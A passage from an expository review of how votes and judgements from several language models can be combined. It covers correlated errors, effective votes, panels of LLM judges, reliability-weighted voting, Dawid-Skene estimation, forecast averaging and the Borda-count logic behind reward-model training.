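where a is the model's average accuracy and r is the correlation between two samples' correctness across questions. In their experiments r averaged 0.78. A model that is right 68% of the time could then gain at most 9.6 points.

Actual gains were much smaller. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models of up to 20 billion parameters on five sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Going from 2 samples to 30 added 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the set. On grade-school maths, a single answer was right 34% of the time, while at least one of 30 was right on 54% of questions. Majority voting could not select those rarer correct answers.

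However, the prompts asked for the answer before the explanation. The two models that reason first whatever the prompt gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 samples, while the others changed by no more than a point. The samples from these two models were also less correlated. Self-consistency was designed for models that reason first, so the small average gain is weak evidence of how well it works for them. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, did not make the vote more accurate in the one model tested, where the extra variety produced different wrong answers.

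Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar pattern when models approved or rejected items such as computer programs and factual claims. Repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, and a majority of three barely improved on a single vote.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Voting across models could in principle do better, since one model's usual answer may be wrong where another's is right. However, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated across models, an early sign that such voting would be less useful than it sounds.

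Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time. The models matched substantially more often, and one closely related pair of Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. The last finding is the biggest problem for anyone building a panel, because the models most worth including are also the most likely to share their remaining errors.

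A test on Colombian law shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Majority voting answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

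Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers but no unsupervised rule can recover them. This is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. A few questions were also unfair to every model, such as two about a resolution whose text was not in the prompt.

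Fortuna and Bertalanič avoided the common problem of choosing and testing panels on the same questions by using half of the questions for each. Their best panel of five models was right 83.2% of the time, above its members' average of 61.0% but below its strongest member's 86.8%. Combining answers worked better when the answer was a number, such as a rough estimate of a physical quantity. Averaging the estimates of five small models on a logarithmic scale gave an error 26% lower than the average member's, and also lower than the best member's. One model's overestimate can partly cancel another's underestimate, but wrong votes do not cancel each other in this way.

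### Effective votes

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much information correlated raters provide. Suppose k raters have errors with the same variance, and the average correlation between two raters' errors is r. The variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k times that of a single rater. For independent raters it would be 1/k times as large. The number of independent raters that would give the same variance is therefore

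effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine raters and r = 0.391, this is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding raters soon stops helping, because the formula can never exceed 1/r.

| Raters, at r = 0.391 | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

Effective votes measure the precision of an average, and they do not determine how often a majority is right. In the opinion-leader model, a correlation of 0.39 removes all the benefit of a very large panel. Li and Hai use a different model, in which each rater's judgement is the sum of a shared part and a private part, both following a normal curve. The error rate of an infinitely large majority is then

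Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgements, which is usually higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong results. If each rater is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, close to the average Li and Hai measured between open-weight models from different families, the majority's error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and then stops. So some benefit survives, but how much depends on which raters err together and on which questions, as well as on the average correlation.

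### A panel of nine judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this measure to nine model judges from seven families. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two observations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Kohli tested the judges on 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally between those on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

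Kohli also simulated a panel with independent errors. The simulation used how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct, at each of the three levels of human disagreement. It drew each judge's vote at random from these frequencies, independently of the other votes, and took the majority. Repeating this 10,000 times per item gave the expected majority-vote accuracy for judges that are as accurate as the real ones and do worse on the same broad groups of items, but otherwise err independently.

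| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall of the real panel, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

With judges who were right about 68% of the time on average, the simulated accuracy on MNLI is 94%, higher than the 87% from the jury theorem. This is mostly because MNLI has three labels. Wrong votes can split between the two incorrect labels, so the correct one can win with only four of nine votes. If the errors split evenly, nine independent raters who are each right 68% of the time would reach about 95%.

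The real judges were often wrong on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. They were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Unanimity was still a useful signal, since the panel was right on only 63% of the other items.

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. The average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

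Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature each left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first reduced it to 1.94, so reasoning made different models' errors more alike on this task. Kohli also found that weighting the votes recovered little of the shortfall.

### The best judge or the average judge

According to Kohli, an earlier study by Verga and colleagues (2024) reported that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared the panel with the average individual judge, whereas Kohli compared it with the best one.

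Kohli's data support this explanation. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items. The panel beat that by 4.5 points but only matched the best judge. The panels that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested also did better than their average member and worse than their strongest.

Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels that scored the panel, which a developer without labelled examples could not do. The best judge was also different for each task, with Qwen3-32B best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best on SNLI. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell which judge is best. With a few hundred reliable labels from the actual task, it is probably better to test the judges and use the best one, at least if it is clearly ahead.

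### Contested items and shared difficulty

Some of what Kohli counts as shared error may be reasonable disagreement with a narrow human majority. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, the winning label had less than half the human votes. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. For items like these, treating the most common human label as the truth counts a difference of interpretation as an error for every judge that shares the minority's reading.

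The effective-votes formula also counts differences in difficulty as dependence. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and, using the same formula, found that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Because the draws were independent for each item, the results fell short of ten only because some items divide people more than others. The nine models' figure of about two should therefore be compared with roughly four to five and a half, which is still much higher.

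Contested labels do not explain the whole effect. The nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a dataset of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The panel was right on 92.7% of these pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best judge and 99.5% for the simulated independent panel.

The simulation allows for shared difficulty too, but only as measured by human disagreement. It attributes 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall to difficulty when it sorts items into three levels, and 13.5% when it uses ten. Some items may be hard for models for reasons that don't apply to people, and the simulation would count the resulting shared errors as dependence between the judges. The distinction matters little to someone relying on the panel's verdict, because the judges are wrong on the same items either way.

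### A panel of 32 judges

In September 2026, Li, Yu and Li repeated the exercise in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* with 32 models from ten providers, many of them much newer, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They used the same three sources of items, again with 100 human labels per item. Scored only on whether they matched the most common human label, the 32 judges gave 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three sources.

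Counting only right and wrong answers discards information when people disagree. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a judge that picks the second label is scored the same as one that picks the third, although the second label is closer to human opinion. Li and colleagues therefore compared the panel with the full spread of human labels in two ways.

The first comparison measures accuracy by the squared distance between the share of judges choosing each label and the share of humans choosing it. On MNLI, one randomly drawn human label has an average squared error of 0.45, and m independent labels have an error of 0.45/m. The panel's error was 0.197, so it was as accurate as about 2.3 randomly chosen people.

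The second comparison, which concerns diversity, replaces r in the effective-votes formula with the average squared correlation between the judges' deviations from the human shares, and converts the result into an equivalent number of random human labels. Squaring shrinks moderate correlations (0.4 becomes 0.16), so this measure gives higher numbers.

| What 32 judges are worth | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
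|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, right or wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Random people, by accuracy of the label shares | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Random people, by diversity of the deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The decision whether a panel can stand in for a survey should rest on the accuracy figure rather than the diversity figure, because judges can deviate from human opinion in many different ways and still share a deviation that averaging does not remove. The accuracy figure suggests that 32 models reproduce the spread of opinion about as well as two to four people chosen at random. Whether models should replace people at all is a separate question about representation.

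Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. If the average correlations stayed the same, an unlimited panel would be equivalent to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 people by the accuracy measure, and the 32 judges already reach at least 94% of those figures. In a separate test, a different set of 32 models labelled online comments as toxic or not, and the figure was even lower, at 1.49.

Choosing panel members well helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate individual models and replaced at most two of them. On all four datasets, they found a replacement that raised both diversity, by 25% to 56%, and accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed models, which largely repeated each other's judgements, ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

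The accuracy gains call for caution because Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same 1,000 items. For a panel of five, there are 3,645 ways to replace one or two members, and an improvement of 0.1 percentage points is just one more correct item. Searching that many panels would probably turn up a small gain by luck. The gains in diversity are much larger and harder to explain by luck, but a developer should still check any chosen panel on new items.

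### Newer and more accurate judges

Several of Kohli's judges, such as GPT-4o, were already old in 2026, but newer and stronger models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 effective votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, had an error correlation of 0.18 on the same pairs and were worth 3.75 effective votes.

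Strong judges' errors may be correlated partly because these judges make few errors, and those fall on the same difficult items. When Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors to adjust for difficulty, the correlation between the strong judges hardly changed, but this adjustment would miss items that are easy for small models and hard for large ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same pairs.

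Panels with more effective votes were not always more accurate. The ten small judges had far more effective votes than the three strong ones, but their majority was right on only 60% of pairs, counting ties as wrong, compared with 93% for the strong judges. Combining six strong judges with five small ones gave 3.83 effective votes and 91.5% accuracy, slightly below the three strong judges alone. On a dataset about the safety of responses, where the strong judges' advantage was much smaller, the same mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Mixing is therefore more promising when the available judges are similarly accurate.

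Shared errors can also make a comparison of two systems look more conclusive than it is. If ten judges assess 100 pairs, they produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair aren't independent when the judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether one group of responses was significantly better than another. On one category of prompts, a test that counted each vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that counted each pair as one observation did so in 52%. A developer who pools the votes may therefore announce an improvement that the evidence doesn't support. Analysing the results by pair avoids this and requires no extra votes.

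### Thresholds other than a majority

A panel that screens responses can use a threshold other than a simple majority. It could require approval from all the judges, or from at least one. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad responses through but rejects more good ones.

Shared errors weaken the protection of a strict threshold. Suppose each of three judges wrongly approves 20% of harmful responses. If their errors are independent, all three approve a harmful response only 0.8% of the time. In the opinion-leader model with a correlation of 0.39, the rate is about 7%. Li and Hai show that if errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote.

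To test whether a better threshold helps in practice, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on fact-checking, maths solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested the thresholds on the other half. They measured loss as the rate of wrongly rejected good items plus the rate of wrongly approved bad ones, with the second weighted by how common bad items are and how much harm approving them does. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit this weighting, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and taking the correlations into account reduced it to 50.77.

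About four fifths of the improvement came from considering which mistakes matter most, and a developer can do that without measuring any correlations. The rest was still clearly above zero, and the two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases. The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used for estimation, so the correlations would have to be measured again for a new task.

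## Weighting models by estimated reliability

Majority voting gives every rater one vote, however accurate they are, so weak raters can outvote a strong one. A weighted vote can prevent this by giving more accurate raters more influence.

### The optimal weight

Suppose a question has K options, one of which is correct, and each is equally likely in advance to be correct. A rater with accuracy p picks the correct option with probability p and each of the K − 1 wrong ones with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). Suppose also that the raters err independently.

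To see how well an option explains the votes, assume it is correct and multiply the probabilities of all the votes. Each rater who chose that option contributes p, and every other rater contributes (1 − p)/(K − 1). Now divide the product by (1 − p)/(K − 1) for every rater. This changes all the options' products by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest. What remains is a factor of p(K − 1)/(1 − p) for each rater who chose the option. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable option is the one with the highest total weight, where each rater's weight is

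log(p(K − 1) / (1 − p))

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the two-option version in 1982. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version and shows that no other rule using only the raters' answers and accuracies is right more often.

With two options, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9, or 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of log 1.5, or about 0.41. Three of the weaker raters have a total weight of 1.22, so the strong rater outvotes them even when all three disagree with it, and is right in 73% of such cases. Six weaker raters can outvote the strong one, but only if they all agree. That happens so rarely that adding all six raises the accuracy of the weighted vote only from 90% to 90.1%.

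With four options, the weights rise to 3.30 for the strong rater and 1.50 for each weaker one, so three weaker raters who agree now outvote the strong one by 4.51 to 3.30. Independent raters who are wrong seldom pick the same wrong option, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Treating agreement this way is risky with language models, because they often pick the same wrong option.

If all raters are equally accurate, they have the same weight and the option with the most votes wins, as in majority voting. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. One who does worse than guessing has a negative weight, so their vote counts against the option they chose.

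### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

The formula requires each rater's accuracy, which is easy to measure only on questions with known answers. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates accuracy from the raters' answers alone. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Guess each rater's accuracy.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each answer to each question is to be correct.
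3. Set each rater's accuracy to the average probability of the answers they gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose raters A, B and C answer ten yes-no questions. All three agree on five, C alone dissents on three, and A and B each dissent alone on one. If we first assume that each rater is right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer has a 98.5% chance of being correct and a two-to-one majority has an 80% chance. A joined a unanimous answer five times, a majority four times and a minority once, so A's new estimated accuracy is (5 × 0.985 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/10, or 83%. C's estimate drops to 71% because C was in the minority three times.

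| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After one round | 83% | 83% | 71% |
| After two rounds | 86% | 86% | 66% |
| Final estimate | 89% | 89% | 63% |

The original method is more detailed. For each possible correct answer, it estimates how often a rater gives each label, so it can detect a rater who overuses one label, but it needs more data.

With two options, accuracies of 11%, 11% and 37% explain the votes as well as accuracies of 89%, 89% and 63%, with every inferred answer reversed. Only the starting guess rules out the reversed solution. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that with three or more options the pattern of answers determines the accuracies, provided that the raters err independently and at least three of them differ from random guessing. The iterative estimation can still settle on a poor solution.

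Shared mistakes do more damage, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose A and B are copies of a model that is right 60% of the time, and C is independent and right 80% of the time. On yes-no questions, A and B always agree, and C agrees with them 56% of the time. Given enough questions, the method rates A and B as 100% accurate and C as 56% accurate, so a developer who trusted these estimates would discard C, the best rater.

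### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule for questions that most people get wrong. Each person answers and also predicts how others will answer, and the option that does best relative to the predictions wins. Suppose 65% of people choose the wrong answer, but the average prediction was 75%. The correct answer then gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so it wins. This can work because people who know the right answer often also know that it is unpopular.

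Ai and colleagues adapted this "surprisingly popular" rule to language models without asking the models for predictions. Across a set of questions, they counted how often one model gives a particular answer when another model gives the same or a different one. They used these frequencies to calculate how many votes each option on a question should expect, and the rule picks the option whose actual votes exceed that number by the most.

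Their example shows how this can fail with two models that always answer yes-no questions correctly and two that guess. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at 2 to 2. Each perfect model's vote can be predicted with certainty from the other's, which raises the expected vote for the correct option to 2.33 and leaves 1.67 for the wrong one. The wrong option wins because its 2 votes are more than expected, which makes it "surprisingly popular". Over all cases, the rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for majority voting with random tie-breaks.

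The inverse surprisingly popular rule calculates the expected votes as if each model had given a different answer from the one it gave. This swaps the two expected totals in the example, so the correct option wins the tie. The rule is right every time here because agreement between reliable models now counts in an answer's favour.

Ai and colleagues prove that, if the models err independently and none does worse than guessing, the inverse rule gives the correct option an average lead at least as large as majority voting does, and the original rule gives it one no larger. Compared with majority voting, the inverse rule gains as much as the original rule loses when there are two options, and a third as much when there are four. The theorem doesn't cover how often each rule is right, but accuracy followed the same order in a simulation. With two options and four models of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%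 accuracy, the original rule was right 79.9% of the time, majority voting 85.1%, the inverse rule 90.5%, and the optimal weights 91.4%.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the original rule does worse with models than with people because models have weaker systematic biases. However, they assume that every model is independently better than chance, which rules out the widely shared misconceptions that the rule was designed to correct. The expected votes also come from averages over all the questions, so they can't reflect that most models will get a particular question wrong. The theorem is a good reason not to use the rule in this form, but it doesn't cover the case where models can predict each other's mistakes on a particular question.

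### Gains on real questions

The inverse rule can also supply the accuracies for a weighted vote. Ai and colleagues ran it on every question and measured each model's accuracy against its verdicts. They also tried another method that doesn't use correct answers, choosing the accuracies that best reproduced how often the models agreed.

The experiments used a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on three datasets. In UltraFeedback, the models predicted which of two responses is better, and in MMLU they answered four-option exam questions. In the third, from the health charity ARMMAN, they predicted which pregnant women and new mothers would drop out of a phone-based information programme. Both ways of estimating the weights gave the same accuracy.

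| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Estimated log-odds weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

Weighting the models beat majority voting by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and on MMLU the best single model was still more accurate than the weighted vote. Panels that included weaker models gained more, up to 14.2 points. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

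When Ai and colleagues added a weaker model from each of the four families, the weighted vote became less accurate on all three datasets. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 90.4% to between 88.5% and 88.6%. If raters' errors are independent and their weights are correct, adding raters can't reduce accuracy, because the rule gives each rater only as much influence as its reliability warrants. So either the estimated weights were wrong or the models shared errors, and quite possibly both.

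### Nine small models

Rozza and colleagues combined nine models with up to 3 billion parameters, whose accuracy ranged from 24% to 75%. The test had 1,560 questions, of which 1,200 came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The rest were 240 questions from MMLU and 120 grade-school maths problems.

They changed majority voting in two ways. First, they kept each model's distribution of answers instead of only its top answer. They sampled every model eight times per question, so a model that gave one answer five times and another three times would split its vote 5 to 3. Second, they weighted the models using estimated accuracies, which they got from a simple form of the Dawid-Skene method without knowing the correct answers.

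| | Equal weights | Weights from correct answers | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per model | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most common of eight answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| Full distribution of eight answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Keeping the distributions raised accuracy from 63.0% to 71.4%, and weighting the models then raised it to 76.9%. The extra samples alone barely changed accuracy (middle row). Distributions probably help because an uncertain model splits its vote across several options, so its guesses count for less.

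The two gains overlap, so their sizes depend on which change is made first. Weighting the models first adds 9.3 points, and keeping the distributions then adds 4.6. Rozza and colleagues report the gains in the reverse order, which makes weighting look less important than it would be for a developer who has only one answer from each model.

Weights estimated from correct answers did no better than weights estimated from agreement. The agreement weights scored 0.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.0 that includes the uncertainty in fitting the weights. This is encouraging for anyone without labelled questions, though the interval is too wide to show that the two methods are equivalent.

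The weighted panel beat its best member, which scored 75.0%, by about two points. Most of the gain came from the maths problems, where that model was weak and the panel scored 20 points higher. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the two scored about the same. Choosing the best single model for each of the four sources would have given 76.3%, so a developer who knows each question's type and which model is best at it could do nearly as well by using only that model.

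Rozza and colleagues also tested the methods from Ai and colleagues on the 1,440 multiple-choice questions, using one answer per model. Majority voting scored 62.3%, the inverse rule 68.9%, and log-odds weights 71.3% or 71.6%, depending on which of two accuracy estimates they used. Rozza and colleagues' own method scored 72.4%, too close to the log-odds scores to call it better. Both of those estimates ranked the models almost perfectly but overstated every model's accuracy, by 10 and 14 points on average. We would expect this overstatement if shared mistakes make models look more reliable than they are.

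Estimating models' accuracies from agreement sometimes failed badly. With one answer per model, the fitting procedure had a second solution that fit the answers better by the procedure's own measure but was right only about 9% of the time. The procedure avoided this solution when every model's initial accuracy estimate was 60%, but always reached it when the initial estimates were 30%. In a version that counted each model's eight samples as a single piece of evidence, 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels collapsed, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. Counting the samples separately prevented the collapse when the procedure began from the usual starting point.

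A developer can often detect such a failure without knowing the correct answers, by checking how often the weighted verdict matches the most common answer. The two matched 17% of the time for the collapsed panels and 67% of the time for the others.

### Why weighting helped one panel and not another

Kohli tested weighted voting on the nine model judges, which together were equivalent to only about two independent votes. He wanted to see how much of their shortfall from a simulated independent panel a better voting rule could recover.

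| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene gave the best result, closing 10.5% of the shortfall on AlphaNLI, but it did worse than majority voting on MNLI. Kohli also tried weights that account for correlations between judges. These closed 20.6% of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI, so they were too unstable to rely on.

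These results are compatible with the large gains that Rozza and colleagues found, because accuracy varied less among Kohli's judges than among theirs. On MNLI, Kohli's judges ranged from 64.4% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini to 71.8% for Qwen3-32B. With three labels, their log-odds weights would range only from 1.29 to 1.63. Any five judges would then outweigh any four, and any four would outweigh any three, so the weights could change a verdict only by breaking a tie. Kohli counted 11 ties in 1,000 items.

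In the panel of small models, the best model has a weight of 2.20 on four-option questions, about the same as the five weakest combined, and the weakest has a weight close to zero. Majority voting, which counted all nine models equally, scored 12 points below the best model, and weighting mostly corrected for the harm done by the weak ones.

The two studies also measure success differently. Rozza and colleagues report gains over an unweighted vote, whereas Kohli reports progress towards a panel with independent errors. Weighting did not make errors independent in either case. When two of the small models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Adding a term for shared mistakes to the method slightly lowered its accuracy.

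Failing to correct for this dependence also made the method overconfident. It gave its verdicts an average probability of 99.1%, but only 76.9% were right. Some of the overconfidence came from treating eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. A developer can therefore use the weights to choose an answer, but the resulting probabilities are not a reliable measure of confidence.

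### Averaging probability forecasts

When raters give probabilities instead of picking an option, the simplest way to combine their answers is to average them. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of a "yes" on 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction market where people trade on future events with play money. He used 160 older questions to train methods for combining the forecasts. The other 94 resolved after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised the outcomes.

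The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The plain average of the 15 forecasts scored 0.313 on the 94 newer questions, and the median scored 0.343. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both of these learned methods did better than any single model.

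However, forecasting 50% for every question would score 0.25. The plain average and the neural network did worse, and the regression did only slightly better. The regression also beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a few questions where the average was badly wrong. Some of the improvement may reflect less extreme forecasts. The regression's forecasts did contain some information, since they ranked a random "yes" question above a random "no" question 63% of the time, while the plain average did no better than chance.

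Douven argues that the regression works by using differences between the models' errors. The regression gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the rest (a rank correlation of 0.48), and barely favoured the more accurate ones. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Douven's explanation fits what we know about shared errors, but a correlation of 0.48 across only 15 models could be due to chance.

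Weights based on past performance may reward a model for remembering the outcomes of old questions. Every model whose training data covered some of the outcomes was more accurate on those questions. On the initial set of 208 questions, most of them older, the average forecast of the five small local models had a Brier score 36% worse than the average forecast of the ten cloud models. On the 94 newer questions, the gap was 9%.

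The human market did much better than the models. On the initial 208 questions, its prices from August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, had a Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the average of the models. Douven notes that Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between 12 models and 925 human forecasters. Those people each made a separate forecast, whereas market traders can react to new information and to each other.

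### Training a model to combine solutions

A weighted vote ignores the reasoning behind each final answer. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to read several candidate solutions and write its own. The model can adopt one of the candidates, correct a mistake, or combine parts of different solutions into an answer that none of them reached.

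Training started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and about 40,000 maths problems with known answers. The same model generated 128 solutions to each problem, which were divided into 16 sets of eight. The model in training read a set, wrote a final solution, and received a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues called a set of answers hard if its most common answer was wrong, and easy otherwise. Training only on hard sets gave little improvement, and so did keeping all the easy ones. Training worked best with all the hard sets plus between 5% and 50% as many easy ones.

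The model was tested on four 30-problem contests, two from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and two from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Results were averaged over 16 sets of solutions per problem to reduce noise.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority of eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
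| Untrained model reads all eight | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Trained model reads all eight | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| At least one of eight correct | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model beat majority voting by 3 to 5 points. This is consistent with the result that majority voting is optimal for equally accurate, independent raters, because that result applies only to rules that use the answers alone. The gains were largest when few of the eight solutions agreed, and the two methods did about equally well when most solutions gave the same answer.

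Weighting each solution by a score from a separate reward model was less successful. Even with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the weighted vote was less accurate than plain majority voting on all four contests. The weighted vote was more accurate on all four when the same small model generated the solutions with its reasoning mode switched off, but majority voting was right less than 20% of the time in that setting.

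The trained model also beat majority voting when it read solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, by about 1 point on each AIME and by 8.4 and 4.3 points on the HMMT contests. But in every test, all eight solutions came from one model, so we don't know how well the trained model would settle disagreements between different models. Training also requires problems with checkable answers, which rules out most preference tasks. The trained model may also accept mistakes that it would have made on its own.

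## How reward training counts votes

The voting rule behind reward training is implicit in the training formula, whereas anyone can inspect the weights in a weighted vote. If each response to a prompt can have its own score, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take a single prompt. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer response y to response z, and let D(y) be the probability that the developer draws y when choosing a response to compare. The two responses in a pair are independent draws. With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss is

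L = −Σ D(y) × D(z) × P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. To find the best scores, we differentiate the loss with respect to r(y). For each opponent z, this score appears in one term for the raters who prefer y and in another for those who prefer z. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so together the two terms contribute D(y) × D(z) times

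−P(y, z) × (1 − σ) + (1 − P(y, z)) × σ = σ − P(y, z)

where σ is short for σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the minimum, these contributions add up to zero over all opponents, which means that

Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) × P(y, z), summed over z

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y, which is the rate at which raters prefer y to a randomly drawn response. The left-hand side is the fitted model's prediction of that rate. Training therefore makes every response's predicted win rate equal to its actual one.

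The left-hand side is also the same function for every response, f(t) = Σ D(z) × σ(t − r(z)), with t set to that response's score. Since f increases with t, one response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

In the earlier example, two of five people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. If the developer draws the three colours equally often, the fitted scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

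| | Raters who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red is better than blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red is better than green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue is better than green | 60% | 78% |

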